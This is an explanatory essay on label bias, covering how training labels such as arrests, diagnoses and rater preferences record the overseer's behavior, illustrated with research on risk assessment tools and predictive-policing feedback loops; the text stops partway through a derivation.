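# When a Training Label Measures the Overseer's Behavior Rather Than the Target Property

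## How a label comes to record the overseer

A training label is the recorded answer that a machine-learning model learns to reproduce, such as a diagnosis in a patient's file, an arrest in a police database, or a rating someone gave an online comment. The overseer is the person, institution or model that produces the label. The target property is what the developers want to predict or improve, such as illness, offending, or how abusive the comment really is. A label carries information about both the overseer and the target property. When the overseer's influence on the label varies systematically from case to case, a model can become very good at predicting the overseer's behavior while everyone thinks it is predicting illness or crime.

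Developers usually build such models by supervised learning, which starts from a table. Each row is a case. Most columns hold features, the facts available when the model makes its prediction, and one column holds the label. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of learning from incomplete labels, has a small table about diabetes, with columns for age, family history, fatigue, urination per day and blurred vision, and a last column that marks the people known to have diabetes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output for each row is close to the label. Developers hold some rows back and score the finished model on them. This held-out test shows whether the model has merely memorized its training rows.

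The held-out rows come from the same files as the rest, though, so the test compares predictions with labels, not with the target property. In the survey's table, a 63-year-old has a positive label. A 25-year-old with a family history of diabetes, who is fatigued and urinates seven times a day, has no label and may or may not be ill. If the developer reads that blank as "healthy", the model will estimate the chance that a patient has a label, when the goal was to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) writes these two probabilities as P(S = 1 | x) and P(Y = 1 | x), where S is the label, Y the true state and x the features.

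Many developers know that they are working with a proxy label, which stands in for something their data doesn't record. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. The interviewees often tolerated an imperfect match between label and concept, especially when the stakes seemed low. Several were stricter about predictive performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7 (the AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5). The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common this is. But a cutoff on predictability favors labels that the features predict well, and an institution's routine may be easier to predict than what the routine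 is supposed to catch.

### The parts of a label

Take one case with features x and true state Y. For it to end up with a positive label, someone has to look at it and then has to record a positive:

P(S = 1 | x, Y) = P(looked at | x, Y) × P(recorded as positive | looked at, x, Y)

The target property appears here only as Y, one of the things on which the two probabilities depend. The probabilities themselves describe the overseer.

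Developers do not see Y, so their data show only an average over its two possible values. If the overseer never records a positive that is not there, the average comes to

P(S = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × c(x)

where c(x) is the share of true cases with those features that the overseer finds and records. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, use this form with a c that depends on the patient's group. Their main example is intimate partner violence, where by one estimate doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases, and where the share differs between racial groups. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give the general version, which allows for false positives:

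P(S = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × (1 − miss rate) + P(Y = 0 | x) × false-positive rate

Both rates may change with x, and that is where the trouble will come from.

The overseer affects the label through attention, treatment or judgment. Attention is which cases someone looks at. Epidemiologists call one version of this surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines it as a difference in how often a condition is found that comes from how doctors detect it, when the actual risk is the same. Judgment is how someone rates a case already in front of them, as an annotator does with a comment or a manager with an employee. Many labels depend on both attention and judgment. For example, an arrest requires a patrol nearby and an officer who decides to make it.

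In treatment, the label is itself something the overseer did or spent, such as a bill. This case fits the product formula least well, because the action can change the target property as well as the record. A patient who joins a care program may cost more while getting healthier, and a model trained on cost would then treat the healthier patient as sicker. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that models trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

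### Error that cancels and error that stays

Many wrong labels do little damage. Suppose a clerk flips one yes-or-no record in ten at random. Among cases with an 80% chance of being positive, the records will show 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A true 60% becomes 58%, and a true 30% becomes 34%. The percentages move toward 50%, but any kind of case that was more likely positive than negative stays that way. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property immunity in *Label Noise*, meaning that a learner that makes no correction for such noise still arrives at the right yes-or-no rule, given enough data. With a numerical label, errors that are as often too high as too low cancel in the average.

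Systematic error depends on the case. If the clerk mistypes only the records of one hospital, or always in one direction, more records will reproduce the pattern more exactly. Let ε be the share of cases in which the labels point to the wrong answer, or only weakly to the right one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the lowest error rate any learning method can guarantee exceeds the best possible by at least about ε/2, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. If ε is 10%, that gap stays at about five percentage points or more however many labels the developers collect. This is a worst-case result, and the error on a particular dataset may be lower. Im and Grigas reach a similar floor, proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, and conclude that getting below it requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

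A systematic difference between label and target property that does not average out with more data is label bias.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Imagine two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offense during the year. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in North, where they patrol heavily, and 10% in South. They arrest no innocent people.

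| District | Offenders | Share of offenders arrested | Arrests | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 40% | 40 | 4% |
| South | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| South, in an alternative world | 25 | 40% | 10 | 1% |

A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate North as four times as risky as South, although the true risks are equal. It will still pass a test on held-out residents, because police arrested 4% and 1% of those people too. Collecting more data can make developers far more confident in the wrong number. With 1,000 residents, chance moves South's arrests by about three in either direction, so the 1% is a loose estimate. With a million residents, the estimate is precise to about a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is still nine points too low.

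The last row of the table shows why nobody can correct this from the arrest file. If South had 25 offenders and police caught 40% of them, the file would contain the same ten arrests, and the four-to-one ratio would be correct. Shanmugam and Pierson point out that in medicine, too, nobody can use recorded diagnoses to tell a rare condition from an underreported one without further assumptions.

The example meets a common requirement in studies of label noise, that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to less than one for every kind of case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that this condition keeps the label informative about the truth. The sums here are 0.6 in North and 0.9 in South. Within either district an arrest is excellent evidence of an offense, but comparisons between the districts go wrong. A yes-or-no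 classifier would not reveal the problem, since "not an offender" is the more likely answer for a randomly chosen resident of either district, whichever label one uses. The damage appears once someone uses the scores to rank people or places.

Giving a model more information about people can make it worse at predicting their behavior, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. They simulated people whose arrests depend both on their behavior and on how heavily police patrol their neighborhood, and then trained two models to predict later arrests. One model used only earlier arrests, while the other also used the neighborhood. The model with the neighborhood predicted later arrests better throughout, but where neighborhood had little influence on behavior, the model without it predicted later behavior better.

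North and South show why. Suppose the 40% and 10% apply to each single offense, and take one person from each district, both with three past arrests. The person in North has probably committed seven or eight offenses, and the person in South about thirty. The person in South is therefore more likely to offend again, but a model that uses the district as a feature gives the person in North the higher score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the general rule that a feature should be left out if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the target property in the other. Developers can compute the first correlation, but the second requires data on the target property, which they lack, so they have to rely on an assumption about how the labels came about. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, the old advice to use every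 available feature still holds.

### Measurement, prediction and missing labels

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a general account of such cases, using a causal diagram of a dataset's history. A decision depends on the features and on facts that only the human decision-maker sees, and it may then affect both the target property and the proxy label. A measurement model links the target property to the label. Everyone who trains on a proxy has adopted a measurement model, usually without writing it down. For example, using arrests as if they were offenses assumes that the two are equal.

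On this account, building a predictor takes two steps, measurement and prediction, and held-out data can check only the prediction. To check the measurement, Guerdan and colleagues recommend, among other things, the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which researchers suppose that a model predicts the label perfectly and ask what worries would remain. In North and South, all of them would. Researchers rarely ask this question, and 66 of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a predictive model treated the proxy and the target as the same thing.

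The framework lists five sources of bias. Measurement error, the gap between the target and its proxy, matters most here. The other four arise where past decisions shaped the outcomes: an intervention changed the result, the outcome was visible only for some people, earlier decisions favored some kinds of people over others, or an unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome.

When an outcome is visible only for some people, the labels for the others are missing, which is a different problem from label bias. For example, a court learns whether a defendant is arrested again before trial only if a judge has released that defendant. The field is blank for people kept in jail, and the developers can see that it is blank. With label bias, the field contains a misleading value. A database that stores "nobody checked" as "no" turns a missing label into a biased one, as the diabetes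 table could do with its 25-year-old.

A model's own prediction errors are something else again. The total error splits in two:

prediction − target = (prediction − label) + (label − target)

A better model, or more data, shrinks the first bracket, and held-out tests measure it. Label bias sits in the second.

That second bracket can distort a comparison between groups. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a condition for an unbiased label under each causal order. If the target property causes the label, as offending leads to arrest, the label is unbiased when people with the same true state have the same chance of a positive label in every group. North and South fail this condition because 40% of offenders are arrested in one and 10% in the other. If the label comes first, as when a first-year grade stands in for finishing a degree, the label is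 unbiased when people with the same label have the same chance of the later outcome in every group.

These conditions support only limited conclusions. A common fairness check tests whether people with the same score have the same outcome rate in each group. If the target causes the label and the label is unbiased, a model that fails this check on the label also fails it on the target. A model that passes on the label may still fail on the target, because a noisy label can hide a real difference, and ruling that out takes further assumptions. Mhasawade and colleagues also simulated 10,000 cases and trained a model on a biased label. The model passed the check on that label but failed it on the true outcome. The failure also appeared when the model was checked against two unbiased proxies, though less clearly with the noisier one. The researchers' method needs at least one unbiased proxy to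 expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do when none exists.

### Preference labels for chatbots

Guerdan and colleagues leave text generation and reinforcement learning out of their framework, but they do include subjective annotation, and chatbot developers rely on a great deal of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Each choice is a preference pair. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these pairs so that it gives any answer a score r, and then train the chatbot, called the policy in this setting, to write answers that score highly. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

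P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The target property is the quality of the answer, and the formula has no term for it. If raters picked the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores would put the longer one about one point ahead, and a test on held-out choices by the same raters would confirm that lead.

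## Arrest records as a stand-in for offending

American judges, parole boards and probation officers often use a risk assessment tool to estimate the chance that a person will commit a new crime. The tool is a formula that turns facts about the person, such as age and criminal record, into a score. Developers can't observe whether someone offends again, so they train these tools on whether police arrest the person again. According to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, most pretrial tools are meant to identify the defendants at greatest risk of missing a court date, of a "new criminal arrest" or of a "new violent criminal arrest".

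Arrests usually serve as features too. In the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a 15-item form that federal probation officers fill in when someone enters supervision, seven or more prior arrests add three points, more than any other answer. If police watch one group more closely than another, that difference affects both the score, through the criminal record, and the label, through the new arrest. The tool can then predict later arrests well partly because the same police habit shaped the score and the label.

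Criminologists know that arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Some think the problem is manageable if one uses only arrests for violent crime.

### The case for violent arrests

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested the PCRA on about 33,000 federal offenders, matching Black and White offenders by age, sex and type of offense. They relied mainly on later arrests for violence, which they call "the most unbiased criterion available", because police have more discretion over drug use or public disorder than over robbery. They also cite evidence that victims' descriptions of robbers match the racial make-up of the people police arrest for robbery, and that people's own reports of serious offending show similar racial differences. They add that when a person's changeable risk factors shift, such as drug problems or unemployment, the chance of a new arrest shifts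 too, which suggests that arrests track behavior.

The tool did well by this measure. A given score corresponded to nearly the same rate of new arrests in both groups, although the scores somewhat overstated the rate of arrests for violence among White offenders.

The argument from changing risk factors is the weakest of the three. Someone who loses a job may commit more crime, but may also spend more time where police patrol, and either would raise the chance of an arrest. The comparison with victims' reports is much stronger. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares the offenders whom victims described in a national survey with the people police arrested that year. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, Black people made up 36% of the offenders and 36% of the arrestees. White people made up 44% and 39%, a difference that was not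 statistically significant. Hispanic people were the exception, at about 16% of offenders and 21% of arrestees, though victims don't always know whether an attacker is Hispanic.

These figures are good evidence that policing alone does not produce the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violence, but they are weaker evidence for using arrest as a label. A risk tool scores individuals, while the shares are averages over the whole country. Police could arrest half the offenders in one city and a quarter in another, and the national shares might still match.

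For drug offenses, even the averages do not match. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) divided the number of marijuana incidents police recorded in 2017–2019 by the number of days on which residents used the drug, as estimated from a health survey. This enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for White people in about 70% of some 2,080 counties. Counting only incidents that ended in arrest made little difference.

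The gap narrowed when the researchers replaced days of use with days on which people bought marijuana in public, but 574 counties still had a ratio above two. Young Black men bought more often than young White men, and more often from strangers and in public places. If the target property is marijuana use, buying in public mostly affects whether police notice, so it is part of the label bias and would explain that bias without removing it.

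The same goes for an older dispute about Seattle, which Butcher and colleagues recount. A 2006 study concluded that race-neutral factors could not explain the city's disparities in drug arrests. A follow-up study concluded instead that police had concentrated on high-crime areas without regard to race, and so encountered more minority residents. The difference matters a great deal for judging the police but less for a model trained on the arrests, since on either account the chance of an arrest for the same conduct differs between groups.

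### Arrest rates in sixteen states

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses the National Incident-Based Reporting System to examine how much the chance of arrest varies for violent crime. Police agencies send this federal program details of the incidents they know about, including many that never lead to an arrest. Victims of violence usually see the offender, so the records often include the offender's race even when police make no arrest.

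The researchers used incidents from 2007–2016 in the 16 states that had submitted all their crime data through the program in 2014. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each either Black or White. That left almost 3.5 million incidents, about three-quarters of them simple assaults. The arrest rate is the share of these incidents that ended in the offender's arrest.

| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
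|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 3,479,346 | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested White offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for every offense, with a wide gap for robbery and assault. This would surprise anyone who expects over-policing to inflate Black arrest figures for all offenses.

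Much of the gap comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of the two areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders and has little effect on the rate for White offenders. Michigan has the same pattern. Police in Detroit made arrests in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and the city had 36% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 2% of those with White offenders.

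South Carolina fits this pattern less well because its gap is large both in the core cities and around them. Even there, agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make fewer arrests per offense. Across the 16 states, the gap for simple assault shrinks to an average of six percentage points when comparing offenders within the same state, and it is usually smaller still within a single police agency. The gap does not disappear, and where it remains, White offenders generally have the higher arrest rate.

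Fogliato and colleagues then held other facts about the incident fixed, including the victim's age, sex and race, any injury or weapon, and whether the two people knew each other. White offenders' odds of arrest were about 27% higher than Black offenders' for robbery and 3% to 4% higher for the two kinds of assault, with no clear difference for rape or murder. The researchers distrust these estimates, which changed in size and sometimes in direction when they used differently weighted samples. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White, but this association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore can't correct arrest data by subtracting a single "effect of race".

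They offer two explanations for the lower rates in places with more Black offenders. One, which criminologists call benign neglect, is that police put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, as most victims of Black offenders are. The other is that residents who distrust the police after a history of over-policing and misconduct are less willing to help them find a suspect. Both might be true, and both would matter less for murder and rape, which police investigate more thoroughly whoever the victim is. The incident files aren't enough to settle the question because they contain almost nothing about cooperation. The one relevant entry, for cases that police closed because the victim would not cooperate, was about equally common in every racial group.

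Some of the variation may come from how agencies report incidents. An agency that leaves incidents without an arrest out of its reports will appear to arrest nearly everyone. Some states also require officers to make an arrest when someone reports violence by a partner, which raises the arrest rate for simple assault. For a model trained on the arrests, these causes are as troublesome as discrimination because they make the same act more likely to produce a label in one place than in another.

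### Why the direction of the error is uncertain

Arrests overstate Black people's share of marijuana offenses but understate their share of the robberies and assaults that police know about. Unreported offenses could in principle change the second finding, but Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, estimated their number from a victim survey and still found that 21% of violent offenses by White offenders led to arrest, compared with 17% of those by Black offenders. When they controlled for the circumstances of the crime, the gap nearly disappeared for assault but remained for robbery.

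A tool trained on "any arrest" has both kinds of error in the same label. If a developer assumed that arrests overstate Black offending and lowered every Black defendant's score to compensate, the scores would move closer to the truth where the predicted arrests are for drugs and further from it where they are for robbery. To correct the scores properly, the developer would need to know the mix of offenses and the local arrest rate for each, but a re-arrest file contains only the arrests.

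The relationship between offending and the label also varies by place, not only by race. At the rates above, someone who commits one simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to get a positive label as someone who commits one in Memphis. A tool trained on data from all of Tennessee will therefore underestimate re-offending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. If its features can't account for the difference between the cities, it will also mispredict re-arrest, with scores that are too low in Nashville and too high in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues note that a separate tool for each jurisdiction would help, but that most places lack the data to build one.

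The chance of arrest also depends on the type of offense. Police make an arrest in about a quarter of the rapes they know of and in more than half of the aggravated assaults. Someone whose future crimes are sexual will therefore look safer than someone equally likely to commit an assault, and a judge who trusts the score may be lenient without good reason. Restricting the label to violent arrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp recommend, removes the drug cases but not this problem. The restricted label is probably the better of the two for comparing Black and White defendants as groups, but it still has substantial errors when used to compare individuals across cities or types of crime.

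### Better at predicting arrest, worse at predicting crime

In the example of North and South, the two imaginary districts with equal crime but unequal policing, adding district as a variable improved a model's predictions of arrest but worsened its predictions of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens.

Let Y be the target property, here later offending, and Y′ the proxy, here later arrest. X stands for the features already in the model and Z for one that somebody wants to add. The simple model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X], the average of the proxy among people with the same X. The complex model predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Each is the best possible prediction of the proxy from its features, so neither a small sample nor a bad fit plays any part in the result. Score both on the target by mean squared error, and the complex model's error minus the simple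 model's error equals

G − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

where G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] is the amount by which adding Z reduces the error on the proxy.

G can't be negative, and it has a plus sign, so the complex model's improvement on the proxy adds to its error on the target. This happens because Z separates the predictions for people whom the simple model treated alike, and the wider spread increases squared error unless the target varies with it, which the covariance measures. If the covariance is zero or negative, the complex model is worse at predicting offending by at least as much as it is better at predicting arrest.

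For a single feature that enters the complex model linearly, this gives the earlier rule about leaving out features whose correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs. It is also better to leave out a feature that has no correlation with the target when the other features are held fixed.

The neighborhood example has two periods, before and after the prediction. Z is how heavily police patrol a person's neighborhood. In each period,

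offending = β × Z + personal tendency

arrests = α × Z + γ × offending + chance

A person's tendency in one period is related to their tendency in the other with strength δ. All variables are in standard deviations from the average, and the researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4. When β = 0, patrols have no connection with how much people offend.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives where patrols are one standard deviation heavier, the heavier patrols explain part of that person's record. That person therefore probably offended less in the past and, since tendencies persist, will probably offend less later too. By the formulas in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' appendix, that person's later offending is expected to be about 0.08 standard deviations lower.

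The same person can nevertheless expect about 0.37 standard deviations more arrests later, because the patrols are still there. The complex model predicts this difference correctly, but anyone who reads its output as a forecast of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order.

This works only if the two people have equal records. When β = 0, patrols and offending would be unrelated without past arrests in the model. Holding past arrests fixed creates the negative correlation, because arrests depend on both patrols and offending (statisticians call such a variable a collider).

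A developer can be right that crime is somewhat higher in the heavily policed areas and still get a smaller squared error by leaving neighborhood out of the model. With the same settings, the correlation between patrols and later offending turns positive when β passes about 0.09, so the rule about opposite signs no longer applies. But the simple model keeps the smaller error until β reaches about 0.38, because up to that point the covariance term is too small to make up for G.

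Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The later re-arrests are real. They trained a simple model on age and number of past arrests, and a complex one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people really committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated the offending outcomes, giving each person the probability

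P(new offense) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of a new offense outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

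The simple model ranked people better by their simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice between them therefore depends on the value of ρ, which a developer would have to argue for because the simulation can't reveal the true value for the county. For the same reason, the result isn't evidence that real tools get worse when they use location, which many common tools leave out anyway.

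In the other case study, the data include the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues on patients whom a commercial tool ranked for extra care by their predicted medical costs. They trained two models to predict future cost, a complex one with 150 features and a simple one with 128 that left out past costs, age, sex and race. They then checked both against whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the program's size, the simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. The records are synthetic but approximate the statistical relationships in the originals. The comparison shows that the effect occurs outside simulations of crime, but it can't show which of the omitted features caused it, because the simple model drops them all at once.

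### When biased decisions help the group they target

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that more biased enforcement can make a model's scores either more or less biased, depending on what the model predicts and which people it is trained on.

In one example, police search pedestrians for contraband. The dataset records whether officers found any, but only for the people they searched. Officers search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband seems high enough, judging partly by things the dataset omits, such as nervous behavior. A biased officer sets a lower threshold for searching Black pedestrians.

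In this invented example, all pedestrians have identical records. Half of them act suspiciously, and 30% of those carry contraband. The other half act normally, and 10% of those carry it. The true rate is therefore 20% for both Black and White pedestrians. Officers search White pedestrians when the chance of contraband is at least 20%, so they search only the suspicious ones. They search Black pedestrians when the chance is at least 10%, so they search all of them.

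| What the model predicts | Cases it trains on | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | Only people whom officers searched | 30% | 20% |
| Search by an officer | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, with "not searched" stored as "none" | Everyone | 15% | 20% |

A model trained only on searches predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians. Officers searched White pedestrians more selectively, so those searches turned up more, and the training data don't include the behavior on which the officers based their choice. If the officers had used the 20% bar for everyone, the predicted risk would have been 30% for both groups. The officers' bias against Black pedestrians therefore lowered that group's predicted risk. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that in their model the predicted risk for the targeted group never rises as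 the bias grows.

The model inherits the bias with either of the other two labels. If it is trained to predict searches, it learns the officers' lower bar for searching Black pedestrians. If it is trained on everyone, with unsearched people labeled as carrying nothing, Black pedestrians look riskier because officers found all of their contraband.

The same reasoning applies to decisions that produce fewer records for the group, such as hiring. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only the strongest of them. A model trained on employees' performance will predict high productivity for Black applicants and recommend hiring more of them. If a manager sets a lower bar for a group to help it, a model trained on the employees may be less favorable to that group.

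Rambachan and Roth tested the mechanism on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008–2013. They deleted some of the recorded searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the file. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. Because the researchers set the bias themselves, the results test the theory but don't measure how biased New York's officers were.

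Reversal requires that the decision-maker control who gets a label, use information missing from the file, and apply a different standard to the group. The recorded outcome must also be unbiased, which it isn't if an officer plants evidence or ignores what he finds on White pedestrians. If the model isn't allowed to use race, the effect may also weaken or change direction, depending on how well the other features reveal a person's race.

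A citywide arrest file meets few of these conditions. It has no entry for an offender whom police never caught, and a developer who treats the missing entry as "no offense" has chosen the last label in the table, with which the model inherits the bias. Court data are more complicated. Pretrial tools train on defendants whom a judge released. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the ones they release will be safer than their files suggest, which lowers Black defendants' risk scores. But the label for those defendants is a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on what the defendants do. The same score can therefore reflect both a reversal that began with the judges and a bias inherited from the police. Rambachan and Roth's theorem does not show which is larger, because it assumes an outcome free of label bias.

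## When predictions decide where police look

Unlike a court's risk score, which has little effect on where police patrol, software that directs patrols changes the labels it will later learn from.

The software forecasts how much crime to expect in each small area of a city, and police send more patrols where the forecast is high. Officers there come across incidents that they would otherwise have missed. They file a record of each one, the software trains on the new records, and the forecast for the area rises again. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call these discovered incidents, as opposed to reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for example by calling 911. The distinction matters because patrols directly determine only the discovered ones. (Language-model training has a comparable loop, in which the model's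 own answers become the material for new ratings.)

The best-known product of this kind is PredPol. It divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its published formula gives each square a rate for each day:

expected rate = background rate + the sum, over past incidents, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Each recorded incident raises the forecast for its square, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Over all later days, one record adds a total of θ expected incidents. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the explanation that the formula suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake leaves a record wherever it happens.

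### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the formula on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health measures drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users live in each part of the city.

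Police records from 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and poor, as in the rest of the city. But the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, and the number of users mostly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It would have sent patrols back to the places that already accounted for most of the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

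Nothing has fed back into the data at this point, so this is ordinary label bias. To simulate the loop, the researchers assumed that patrols would increase recorded crimes in each targeted square by 20%, and they added the extra incidents to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then became much larger than in the original run. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they actually find.

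PredPol said that police should not use its software for drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drugs were only the test case, and that any model trained on uncorrected police records would have the same problem. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites an email in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the things PredPol could predict. The news site The Markup later found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offenses for Piscataway, New Jersey. The company's chief executive said that it advises against such predictions but that agencies make their own decisions.

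So some police did use PredPol for drugs. The objection still limits how far the Oakland result applies to other crimes, because burglary victims usually call the police, while drug buyers rarely report their own purchases.

Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of users' homes may not show where drug crime happens. HRDAG answered that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties, and that about 65% of the incidents in the police data were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. This is a reasonable defense of a rough estimate, but it doesn't show how much of the 200-fold gap comes from patrols and how much from drug use or dealing in plain view. A better reply is that the loop doesn't depend on the map of homes. The algorithm used only police records, and even if those had started out representative, the patrols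 it directed would have made them unrepresentative by adding to them.

### An urn with two colors

Ensign and colleagues use a model with two areas, A and B, and one police officer to show mathematically that the loop does not necessarily correct itself as data accumulate.

An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in area A and a black ball for every recorded incident in area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area that color represents. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B, and each discovery adds another ball of the same color. The model includes no prejudice, and these probabilities are the true crime rates, so the officer is equally observant in both areas.

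Suppose first that both rates are 10%. The urn then gains a ball of the color drawn on one day in ten, on average, and otherwise stays the same. This is a Pólya urn. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls of each color.

If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red and 400 black, the share will almost always end up within about three points of 60%. Crime rates don't affect the result. The loop preserves the old imbalance when the starting file is large, but chance can create a lasting difference if the file is small. In the earlier example, where North and South had equal crime but 40 and 10 arrests, this process would on average keep 80% of patrols in North indefinitely.

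Now let the rates be 10% in A and 11% in B. If x is A's share of the balls, and therefore of the patrols, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

x × λ_A / (x × λ_A + (1 − x) × λ_B)

A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%, so ideally it would get 47.6% of the patrols. But if x is 47.6%, the formula gives A only 45.2% of new incidents. That is less than A's share of the existing balls, so x falls. The same happens at every value of x between 0 and 1, so x keeps falling toward zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the one-percentage-point difference between A and B eventually sends all the patrols to B.

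This result describes the very long run. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each color would need nearly 800 years of daily visits before B's share reached two-thirds. The process is much faster if the crime rates are further apart, if many officers patrol, or if the software discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland neighborhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing 1% of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to the first neighborhood, although a share proportional to its incidents would have been 56.7%.

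### When residents report crimes too

Real police files also contain reported incidents, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let w_d be the weight of discovered incidents and w_r the weight of reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1, and suppose that residents also report crime at the true rates. On an average day the two records grow by

A: x × w_d × λ_A + w_r × λ_A

B: (1 − x) × w_d × λ_B + w_r × λ_B

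The patrols settle where A's share of this growth equals x. That condition is a quadratic equation, and the relevant solution is

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r × λ_A / Δ)

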